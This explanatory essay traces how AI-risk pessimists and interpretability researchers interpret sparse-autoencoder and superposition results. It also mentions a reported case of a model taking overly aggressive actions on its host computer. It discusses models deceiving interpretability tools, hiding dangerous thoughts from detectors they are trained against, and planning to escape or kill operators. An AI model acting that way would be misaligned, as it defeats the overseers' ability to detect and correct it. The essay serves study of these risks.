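# How AI-risk pessimists and interpretability researchers cite the same results

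## The two groups, and what it means to read a concept inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Opinions differ widely on how far it has come. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic announced "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model" in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) guessed that the field was between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be. They gave that figure in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

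Both statements can be true. A first look can be detailed and still take in very little.

The interpretability researchers work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, smaller laboratories and universities. In this report, "pessimists" means writers at or close to MIRI who expect superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone. The term does not include the many other people who doubt interpretability but do not share that forecast.

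The two groups agree that nobody understands how current models do what they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, says that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares quote an OpenAI researcher to the same effect. They call themselves fans of interpretability research and want more money spent on it. The two groups disagree about how much the results so far amount to, and whether the understanding still missing can arrive in time.

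### Weights, activations and features

A language model is a very long calculation that uses numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. When someone types a prompt, the software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute new numbers from the old ones. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every word. Each position where an activation appears is a neuron.

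Anyone who has the model on a computer can print out all of these numbers, but printing them doesn't show what they mean. Most of the field studies activations. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as asking what an AI is thinking and leaving aside the harder question of why. Sharkey and colleagues similarly complain that their own field pays little attention to how the weights compute the structure that researchers find in the activations.

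Looking for one neuron per concept fails because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers instead treat a model's activations as a point in space. Just as two numbers give a point on a plane, several thousand activations give a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, called a feature, and that the activations reach further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. A space has only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions, but it has room for many more if the directions can overlap a little. The leading explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a model uses these overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions.

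In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks and found that they did pack in more features than they had dimensions, with the features' directions forming triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. This packing causes interference, so a measurement of one concept picks up traces of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the scheme can still work if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at once. The interference is then rare and small, and a nonlinear step can suppress it.

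It is uncertain how much of this holds for large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* said it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally right or merely useful.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing beforehand what the concepts are. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of non-negative feature strengths, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x by multiplying each feature's direction by that feature's strength and adding the results to a fixed offset, which produces a copy, x̂.

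Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, trained their autoencoders to make the following quantity as small as possible on average, with each direction scaled to length one:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, which is larger for worse copies. The sum in brackets is the sparsity penalty, which is larger for copies that use more features or stronger ones, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two later designs that get sparsity in other ways. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the K largest strengths, and a JumpReLU autoencoder sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero.

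The full set of directions is the feature dictionary. The formula has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the way of rebuilding the activations that minimises the formula also uses the model's own concepts, and they check this afterwards by collecting the texts on which a feature is most active and looking for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the quantity they minimised is only a proxy for interpretability, which was their actual goal.

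### Three colours in two neurons

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A network with two neurons must store three concepts: red, green and blue. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−0.50, 0.87) and blue is (−0.50, −0.87). The three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, as far apart as three directions on a plane can be. The network stores a colour by multiplying each direction by the amount of red, green or blue in that colour and adding the results. Neither neuron stands for any one colour, because the first changes with all three and the second with both green and blue.

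A dictionary for this network can use the same three directions. In this example, its encoder multiplies each activation by the matching number in a direction, adds the two products, subtracts 0.1, and replaces any negative result with zero. Pure green at full strength gives the activations (−0.50, 0.87). Along the green direction the products add up to 1, so the encoder outputs 0.9. Along red and blue they add up to −0.5, so it outputs zero for both, which separates green from the other two.

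The autoencoder reports a strength of 0.9 rather than 1 because the error and penalty then add up to less. With λ at 0.2, a perfect copy has no reconstruction error but a penalty of 0.20, while a strength of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.18 and an error of 0.01, for a total of 0.19. The sparsity penalty thus makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of whatever it finds. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it significantly harms real dictionaries.

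The same recipe gives these results for other colours:

| Colours present | Activations | Encoder output |
|---|---|---|
| green 1 | (−0.50, 0.87) | green 0.9 |
| red 1, green 1 | (0.50, 0.87) | red 0.4, green 0.4 |
| red 0.33 (dark red) | (0.33, 0) | red 0.23 |
| red 1, green 0.67, blue 0.67 (salmon) | (0.33, 0) | red 0.23 |
| red 1, green 1, blue 1 (white) | (0, 0) | nothing |

When red and green are both present, the encoder identifies the right two colours but gets their strengths badly wrong, because the two directions interfere. Dark red and salmon produce identical activations, so no method that looks only at these two neurons can tell them apart. The training objective favours the explanation with the smaller total (0.33 against 2.33), which is dark red. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the activations determine the colour if at most two of the three concepts are ever present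 together. If that assumption fails, the dictionary can rebuild the activations almost perfectly and still identify the wrong colour.

### Steering and linear probes

Researchers can also use a dictionary to change what a model does, which is called steering. Templeton and colleagues split the activations into the part the autoencoder rebuilds and the part it misses. They set one feature to a chosen value, rebuild the first part with the new value, add the missed part back unchanged, and let the remaining layers run on the result. They do this at every token.

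Suppose that the two-neuron network has just processed pure green and a researcher wants red.

1. The encoder outputs green 0.9, which the decoder turns into (−0.45, 0.78). The leftover is (−0.05, 0.09).
2. The researcher sets red to 5, far above its normal maximum of 0.9. The decoder now produces (4.55, 0.78).
3. With the leftover added back, the activations are (4.50, 0.87), and the run continues from there.

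These activations measure 4.5 along the red direction and −1.5 along the green direction, and the encoder would turn the negative value into zero. The push towards red has removed the green, although nobody changed the green feature directly. Something similar may happen in real models. Templeton and colleagues usually had to set features beyond any value seen in their data to get interesting effects, and at around a hundred times the maximum observed value the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. At ten times the maximum, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude describe itself as the bridge. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) still uses this procedure.

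With a linear probe, the researcher instead starts with a concept and looks for its direction. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with three neurons. If their activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) over many texts about cats, that is a candidate for the cat direction, and activations that point the same way suggest that cats have come up. In practice, researchers usually train a simple classifier on labelled examples with and without the concept.

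Probes take little compute to train, but they find only the concepts someone chose to look for. They also detect correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that activations can carry information about a concept even if the network never uses that information to produce its answer. An autoencoder needs no labels, and *Steering LLMs?* treats it as a large set of linear probes for concepts that nobody has named yet.

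Templeton and colleagues informally compared steering with dictionary features to steering with directions found by a simpler method. They chose seven concepts for which steering with a feature had worked, and built a rival direction for each from a handful of example texts. The rival steered about as well in two cases and failed in five. Choosing the concepts this way favored features, so the result is only limited support for dictionaries. They also acknowledged that simpler methods with more examples might do as well or better.

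### Four things that "understanding" can mean

People who say that they understand a model, or that nobody does, may mean any of four things by "understand": naming a concept in the model, changing the model's behaviour through that concept, tracing how the model computes an answer, or guaranteeing that nothing dangerous has been missed. Anthropic's May 2024 announcement was mostly about the first two. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the field to the standard of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the complete meaning of every number in it. That standard includes the third sense and much of the fourth.

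Naming is the most modest of the four. A feature should be named after a concept only if the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and Templeton and colleagues tested for this. They had more trouble testing whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, and left that to future work. Anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm needs this second condition to hold, because a feature that is active only when the concept is present may still miss most instances of it.

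Changing a model's behaviour by altering a concept inside it gives evidence of cause that a probe alone cannot. It does not show what role the concept normally plays in the model, and guessing that role from the concept's name can be badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten recounts a case from Anthropic's report on its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active while the model took overly aggressive actions on the computer it was running on. Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features, and the model became more aggressive. According to the blog, the features were part of a pattern like "this is risky, so I should not do it". The names may have been accurate, but suppressing the features had the opposite of the intended effect.

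To predict that result, the researchers would have had to trace the computation. A traced computation is called a circuit, and it consists of a set of components, the connections between them, and an account of what each contributes to the answer. Researchers can trace circuits in small cases. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a method based on waves that its investigators recognised only in retrospect. Their demanding definition of understanding requires enough knowledge of the mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish some other practical goal. A dictionary on its own doesn't meet this definition, because it describes activations but not the mechanisms that produce them. Anthropic acknowledged this in its announcement, writing that the circuits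 were still to be found.

The guarantee needs a different kind of evidence from the rest. One good example is enough to show that a concept is present, but no number of examples can show that there are no others. For that, a researcher needs to know the method's coverage, the share of the model's concepts or computation that it accounts for. One rough test is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's copy and see how much worse the model gets. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

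A dictionary that scored well on that test could still miss concepts, because the test measures only lost performance. In the two-neuron network, the dictionary's copy of white is perfect, yet the encoder outputs nothing, even though white contains all three colours at full strength. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features there were in the model they studied, and no way to know when they had found them all.

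## 2019 to 2022: what each side said interpretability would have to do

Several years before Anthropic's 2024 announcement, people on both sides had written down what they wanted from interpretability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019), is a detailed early statement of the hopes. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Hubinger wrote the piece after long exchanges with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

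### Four uses for interpretability

Hubinger lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could make AI safer, in Olah's order of importance. The first is auditing. Before releasing a model, its developers examine it with every tool they have to see what it actually learned. If it learned the wrong thing, such as a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they throw it away and try again, which Hubinger calls a mulligan. He adds that the AI must not be actively trying to deceive the tools. Ideally, developers would also audit each generation of models as they build it instead of waiting until just before release.

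Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher changes a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher gets only the changed network and must use interpretability tools to identify the change, without looking at the network's mistakes. The team wanted tools that catch problems reliably, whether or not a researcher happens to look in the right place. But the game doesn't test Hubinger's condition, because the opponent is a person who makes one change and then stops, and a network that labels pictures has no plans to hide.

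The second use is to design models deliberately. Developers mostly improve them by trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores best. If they understood why a model works, they would also know more about where the next one might fail. Olah also expected attitudes to change, as they might among people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood. These people may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure properly, they notice when nobody has done it.

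Third, developers with good enough tools could give feedback on how a model reaches its answers, whereas training normally rewards or penalises only the output. Hubinger quotes an article by Olah and his co-authors that proposes such feedback and also warns that it "may lead to the model fooling us".

Olah called the last use a microscope. Developers would train a network to predict data and read out what it had learned, without ever letting it act in the world. Olah contrasted using Google Translate with having access to everything about language that is implicit in its network. He thought such systems would probably lose out to AIs that act on their own, so he put most of his hope in the other three uses.

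Most of what interpretability was asked to do required far more than naming some of a model's concepts. According to Hubinger, one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety was that Olah thought very strong interpretability was possible at all. A compiler turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, and Olah imagined doing the reverse, turning a network back into code that people can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would accurately represent the model. Much other interpretability work aimed only to approximate what a network does in particular cases. Olah was optimistic because networks seem to learn meaningful features, so people willing to inspect every neuron could eventually understand them all. Superposition makes this harder because a single neuron can help represent several unrelated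 features.

### Yudkowsky on Olah in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests in an online chat. The edited transcript came out that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). Asked about the AI safety community, he said he felt very grim. He said Olah was going to get "far too little done far too late". He expected that when a dangerous AI arrived, researchers would be able to show an interesting pattern in layer 47 of the network, when they needed to know whether the AI was plotting to kill them. But he also said that Olah was at least trying to do work "on a pathway to anything important at all", and that this made him "exceptional in the field".

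This was high praise by the standards of that conversation. Apart from Olah and a few others, Yudkowsky saw "a vast desert" of work that seemed to him mostly fake, pointless or predictable. He also doubted that more money would help, since he thought it would just produce more low-quality work. That doubt was about alignment research as a whole, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, so it doesn't strictly contradict his later call for more spending on interpretability. Still, his emphasis changed noticeably.

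A guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he valued small steps over decades no less than the guest did, but suspected that the guest expected dangerous AI to arrive later and alignment to be easier. The judgment "too late" therefore depends on estimates of how soon such an AI will exist and how much researchers must understand before it does. Yudkowsky gave no number for either in that exchange. Someone with different estimates could share his opinion of Olah's work and still expect it to succeed.

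### "AGI Ruin": can anyone tell, and would it help?

Nine months later Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, which he introduced as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Points 25 to 33 are about interpretability. In the copy on MIRI's website, he says he would accept a powerful AI that carries out one enormous task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also says that none of the difficulties are impossible in principle and that people could overcome them with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he argues that they will get neither.

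Point 25 turns the 2021 complaint into an argument. According to this argument, nobody knows what is going on inside the huge tables of numbers that make up a model. The available tools graph a layer's attention, meaning which parts of the text it draws information from, but the graphs don't show whether the system was planning to kill us, which is the question that matters.

Point 25 was a fair description of 2022. As a forecast, it also needs the premise that the tools will not improve enough in time, and it gives no argument for that. In *On AGI Ruin* (2022), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who says he does not work in AI safety and lacks technical knowledge of it, raised a similar doubt. He agreed with most of the list but did not feel he knew enough about people's future ability to look inside models "to have so little hope". Olah's idea of turning networks back into readable code gives a more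 positive reason to doubt the forecast, since a complete translation would include any plans. In 2019, however, his evidence came from image networks, and finding a feature for dogs does little to show that plans can be found.

Yudkowsky also needs interpretability more than most optimists do. In point 31 he argues that an AI that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive people, so nobody can rely on watching its behaviour. If he is right, answering the question in point 25 requires looking inside the model.

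In point 26, he supposes that interpretability has worked and researchers can see that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill everyone. The argument, including his premises from points 4 to 6, is as follows.

1. The company that discovers the plan refuses to run the system.
2. Other developers carry on. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
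3. To prevent this, someone must use an AI for a task large enough to stop everyone else, which takes a very powerful AI. His example of the scale required is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he says he doesn't advocate it.
4. Knowing that the medium-strength AI is dangerous does not enable anyone to build a powerful one that is safe.

He concludes that humanity would only die "with more dignity".

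One objection to the fourth step is that a good tool would give researchers more than a yes or no. Under Olah's scheme, they would discard the dangerous model, change how they train, and look inside the next one. Over many rounds they could learn which training methods produce plans of this kind. They could not learn this from behaviour if the models hide their plans. Yudkowsky grants in point 3 that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But he argues in points 12 and 13 that many problems will first appear in systems that are already dangerous, so a method that works on weak models may fail on strong ones. That is a good reason not to trust such experiments completely, but they can still be useful.

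Mowshowitz objected to the second step, and said the short time limit was the claim that convinced him least. One group might have an insight or a level of skill that others take years to match, which would leave more time for retries. Proof that an AI was planning mass murder might also persuade rivals or governments to stop, whereas Yudkowsky assumes in point 26 that Facebook's AI laboratory would go ahead regardless. Yudkowsky responds to proposals of this kind in point 4, where he says that if all the powerful developers hold back, that only delays the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. Mowshowitz thought that his doubts, even if correct, would mostly not change what people need to do.

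### Training against a detector

Point 27 applies to the third use in Hubinger's list. If developers train a model so that a detector for dangerous thoughts stays silent, the model may end up with fewer dangerous thoughts or with ones that the detector misses. Training favours both outcomes equally, because only the detector's reading counts towards the score. The process that makes the model safer can therefore make the detector less useful. Olah and his co-authors had already given much the same warning, so the two sides agreed about the mechanism.

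The danger is smaller when developers use the detector only to audit finished models. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a dangerous model, and that an audit catches nine in ten of these and never rejects a safe one. Out of 100 runs, the audit rejects 45 models and passes 55, of which 5 are dangerous. A developer who retrains until a model passes therefore ends up with a dangerous one about 9% of the time, compared with 50% without the audit. If the runs are independent, the 9% figure doesn't depend on the number of retries.

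Training against the detector can spoil this, because each small adjustment to the weights can push the model towards whatever the detector misses. In the worst case, all 50 dangerous models learn to pass, and the risk returns to 50% even though no audit finds a problem. Real audits fall somewhere in between. Training runs share data and methods, so they may share a weakness that the audit never catches, and a developer who keeps changing the recipe until the detector stops flagging models is slowly training against it too.

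Yudkowsky claimed only that training against a detector of dangerous thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for hidden ones. He didn't try to settle the balance, which depends on whether training can more easily remove a dangerous thought or disguise it. Hubinger accepted the risk, but saw a huge benefit in steering training away from bad models that nobody can interpret. Developers could also keep some detectors out of training and use them only for audits. Those detectors might catch thoughts disguised from the ones used in training, provided the two sets don't share blind spots.

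### Alien thoughts

In point 33, Yudkowsky argues that people would not understand a model's thoughts even if they could see past the numbers, because a model does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use. His example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, whose contents he calls "very likely, incredibly alien". If he is right, a tool could report a model's thoughts with perfect accuracy and its users still wouldn't know whether the model was planning to kill them. He offers no experimental evidence for this claim.

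Olah had guessed that models would become easier to interpret for a while as they grew more capable. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and more powerful ones have clearer concepts. He had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to last until models were roughly as capable as people, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become quite alien. The evidence for this was weak. Both networks had learned to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen, so it is not very surprising that their concepts looked familiar.

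On Olah's view, interpretability would be useful up to AGI, though perhaps not far beyond it. Hubinger was more hopeful. He thought the decline past that point came from assuming that people would interpret models without help, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up. Yudkowsky had already rejected a similar proposal in the 2021 chat, arguing that giving human overseers AI support does not explain how they get from thoughts they can check to powerful outputs they can trust.

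Point 21 of the same essay gives another reason to doubt point 33. Yudkowsky argues there that reality corrects wrong beliefs, so training pushes a capable system towards something like a single answer about what the world is like. A model that predicts the world well might therefore share many human concepts. Yudkowsky could reply that two minds can make the same predictions with very different concepts. For evidence, researchers can check whether features become harder to name as models improve, although they may overlook the features they cannot name.

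### Payor's goalpost

In his commentary, Mowshowitz said he had heard that interpretability was making progress and that people had some idea of what was inside these models. James Payor, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this progress was not yet relevant to the dangerous systems still to come. The results he had seen covered parts of perception in image networks, where certain visual concepts appear in those networks, and some of the structure that small language models use to pass information around.

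He then said that researchers would have to "watch concepts move through a large mind made out of a blob of numbers", accurately enough to notice when the mind was forming an understanding of its operators, planning to disable them and escape, or doing anything much subtler that was still lethal.

Payor had joined MIRI's research team in late 2018 (MIRI, *December 2018 Newsletter*, 2018), but he gave this as his own opinion. His website in 2026 still lists ways of making AI systems legible among his research interests.

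Payor's standard is stricter than the question in point 25. Watching concepts move means tracing a computation in a large model, and his words about subtler dangers come close to asking for a guarantee that nothing has been missed. Olah's readable code would meet this standard if it were faithful to the whole network and people could follow it. The two men therefore differed less about what researchers would need than about whether they could get it. Olah thought they could get it with enough work, while Payor thought interpreting a messy AGI would be about as hard as building a cleaned-up version with the same abilities, and that AI systems were getting messier every year.

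That comparison may overstate the difficulty. Researchers could notice a model's plan against its operators without explaining how the model does arithmetic or writes poetry, and a fairly simple detector might be enough if such plans leave recognisable traces. But such a detector covers only the plans that someone thought to look for. Payor also wanted to catch plans that nobody had thought of, and that may require a nearly complete account of the model.

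In other comments, Payor argued that much of this research, if successful, will also make it easier to build more capable AI, which he considered a strong reason not to publish it. Hubinger reports that Olah accepted the risk. Olah thought the main question was whether deliberate design could beat automated searches for better networks. If it could, capabilities would advance faster, but developers would also start designing models they understood. If it could not, interpretability would have neither effect, but auditing would still be worth doing. He was willing to bet that the good would outweigh the harm.

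## 2023: the first feature dictionary, and the claim that the black box had been solved

In October 2023 Olah's team at Anthropic published a dictionary of features for a very small language model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activity of 512 neurons into thousands of features, most of which seemed to have a single meaning. The team credited Lee Sharkey and others, who had already posted interim reports on the same method. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) worked on it in parallel, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A month after Anthropic's paper, a venture capital firm told the US president that AI models were no longer black boxes.

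### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

The model had one layer, and Bricken and colleagues called it the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to prevent neurons from having several meanings by training models in which very few neurons are active at once. This removed superposition, but single neurons still had several meanings. They explain why with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The network reads four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron is on only for A, the network is always right about A but must guess among three words otherwise, so its average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses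 between two words, so its average error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues gave up on this approach for language models, which was a setback for Olah's hope of deliberately designing models that people can understand.

The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the model's activations, without changing the model itself. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team mostly studied one with 4,096. They set aside 168 features that were never active in 100 million samples and another 292 that were almost never active and behaved oddly, which left 3,636.

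"Towards Monosemanticity" begins with a few features chosen because they were easy to check. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Arabic's share was 98% when the feature was strongly active and only 25% when it was barely active. The feature also missed some Arabic. In a random sample, it stayed off for five examples of the prefix meaning "the", where a different Arabic feature was active instead. A monitor for Arabic text that used only the main feature would have missed them. But nobody would have found this feature by studying neurons one at a time, since the neuron that matched it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers trained a second model from a different random start, its dictionary had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91).

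To find out whether typical features were as clear, Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the paper, scored a sample of features and neurons without being told which were which. He looked at weak activity as well as strong, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning if researchers look only at its strongest examples. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not guess what it represented. One rater from within the team is weak evidence for the absolute scores, but the gap between features and neurons is very large.

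An automated test gave a similar result. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron, and a language model then used the explanation to judge which words that feature or neuron makes more likely. The judgments were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, when guessing would give 50%. The explanations were useful but left out a lot.

The features might have reflected patterns in the training text rather than anything about the model. To check this, the researchers built a dictionary for the model with its weights shuffled. Many of the features in this dictionary responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The trained model therefore had structure that did not come from the text alone.

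*Towards Monosemanticity* described how much of the model its dictionary covered as "the question we're least able to answer". Replacing the neurons' activations with the dictionary's approximation of them did 21% as much damage to the model's predictions as deleting the neurons' contribution entirely, so by this measure the dictionary recovered 79% of that contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. The paper warned against treating these figures as the share of the model that people understood, since some features were not cleanly interpretable and each further gain might take many more features than the last.

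Larger dictionaries also split concepts into finer ones. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One of the three made no sense to the researchers until they noticed it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They had not been looking for this distinction, so the method can find things nobody had in mind, which Payor had said a safety tool would need to do. But the splitting makes it hard to know when a dictionary is complete. Bricken and colleagues thought there might not be a correct number of features.

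### What remained unknown about larger models

Anthropic said in its summary for the public, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, that it felt for the first time that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science".

The engineering alone would be difficult. Bricken and colleagues considered a single layer of 10,000 neurons with a hundred features for each neuron. An autoencoder for that layer would have a million features and about 20 billion weights. Because many features are rare, it might also have to train on a large part of the text that the model had learned from. They thought training it could cost more than training the model.

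Several of Bricken and colleagues' other open questions were scientific, though, which makes the public summary look too confident. They did not know whether the method would work on attention, or how many features and how much data a larger model would need, which they wrote would determine whether the method could scale to the most advanced models. They had no systematic way to recognise a good feature and said they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent. Even with a perfect dictionary, researchers would have to combine an enormous number of small facts to understand the whole model. AI might do that for them, but Bricken and colleagues noted that leaving the understanding of AI to AI "may not be fully satisfying".

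A one-layer model is also unusually easy to study because its features act almost directly on the choice of the next word, whereas many features in a deeper model act on other features. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this might make their results less likely to carry over to deeper models, but they were encouraged that others had found interpretable features in a six-layer model.

The paper includes a comment by Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who had repeated the work on a different one-layer model. He reported that the core results "seem to replicate". But more than half of his features were almost never active, and these rare features all had nearly the same encoder direction. He could not work out what that direction meant.

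### Andreessen Horowitz tells two governments that the problem is solved

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a far stronger claim than anyone at Anthropic had. In a letter to President Biden, it wrote that advocates of AI safety rules often call AI models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, which anyone can download. The firm said the same to the UK Parliament. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* reproduces the passage.

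The letter followed Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The Press Herald reported that the firm had written to Biden about its concerns, and *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023), a blog post dated 3 November, discusses the letter. The British document is harder to date. The firm wrote it for a House of Lords inquiry, which took evidence from July to September 2023 according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, by the trade association techUK. Yudkowsky and Soares say the document came after the letter. If they are right, the firm submitted it after the call for evidence had closed.

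The passage names no paper, method or model. *Towards Monosemanticity* came out a month before the letter, so the firm may have had it in mind, but nothing in the wording suggests this. If so, the firm was presenting a partial account of 512 neurons as a solution for all of AI.

The claim helped the firm's broader case against regulation. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* argued that academics need open-source models for their research and that heavy rules could give China the lead in AI. One argument for regulation is that developers who publish a model nobody understands do not know what they are releasing. That argument would be much weaker if the black box problem had been solved. Publishing a model's weights does not solve it, because people can read the numbers without understanding what they mean.

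Yudkowsky and Soares report that Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false", and did not think it could be a reasonable misunderstanding. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, but later admitted under questioning that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the statement "clearly incorrect", but said he did not care much about the issue. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

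Interpretability researchers and pessimists both rejected the claim that the black box had been solved. The man who had replicated Anthropic's result was among the firmest in saying that such results had not solved the problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite him as an authority. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, is listed with Casado as a speaker in the Office of Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. In an essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that people are right to be concerned that developers don't understand their own AI systems.

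### Was it false to call models inscrutable?

Earlier in 2023, critics had accused Yudkowsky of the opposite exaggeration. In March he published an essay in *Time* calling for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. He described the inside of these systems as inscrutable arrays of numbers that nobody knows how to decode.

In an online discussion of the essay, one critic said that the claim was untrue and that Yudkowsky must know it, because researchers had published partial analyses of how networks work and how to control them. The critic added that if Yudkowsky thought this research was no help, he should say so rather than talk as though it did not exist. Another reader defended him, saying it was hard to think of another technology that people had built but understood so little.

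A second defender said Yudkowsky had denied only that people know what goes on inside large models, and had not disputed that interpretability had made progress. Yudkowsky had praised Olah's work several times. The defender argued that nobody alive could write by hand the algorithms a large model has learned, and that this showed how little anyone knew. In the same sense, people say we have no idea how the brain works, even though neuroscience exists.

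Another critic answered that this standard was much too high, since someone can know a lot about a video game, and even alter it, without being able to build one. This critic was willing to consider the claim that progress was too slow, but objected to treating knowledge as either complete or absent.

The critics were right that it was an exaggeration to say nobody could decode anything inside a neural network. By March 2023, researchers had worked out how a small network does modular addition. But Yudkowsky was writing about the largest models, and the defenders were right that nobody could explain how those produce most of what they do. *Towards Monosemanticity* didn't change this, although it made the claim, taken literally, harder to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares later guessed how far the field still has to go, which is the kind of claim the critic had been willing to consider.

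One reader defended the stronger wording, arguing that a simple message works better with a wide audience when the fate of the world is at stake. This is a poor defence because it implies that the wording left something out.

The second defender pointed out that the critic expected findings from weak systems to carry over to much stronger ones, while Yudkowsky did not. Each decoded network therefore gives much more hope to someone who shares the critic's expectation than to someone who shares Yudkowsky's. Another participant linked to a betting question about interpretability that Yudkowsky had posted, due to close at the end of 2026. A sceptic replied that its wording made it very easy to move the goalposts.

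### Why a pessimist might count a breakthrough as a cost

Soares was concerned instead about what would happen if interpretability succeeded. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), published that spring, he wrote that he still supported the field and thought it was some of the best work that many people could do in small steps. But like Payor, he worried that it could help people build more capable AI. He expected that a field good enough to change humanity's prospects would come across serious capability improvements "before it saves us". He thought researchers would then need to keep their work private, ideally within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use it to advance capabilities.

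He did not think the field was close to that point. He wanted it to grow and acknowledged that secrecy would hinder that. He also thought it much more important to stop publishing research that directly makes AI more capable. By this reasoning, an early result like the 2023 dictionary should do little harm, but a much better one could bring dangerous AI closer while also helping researchers understand it.

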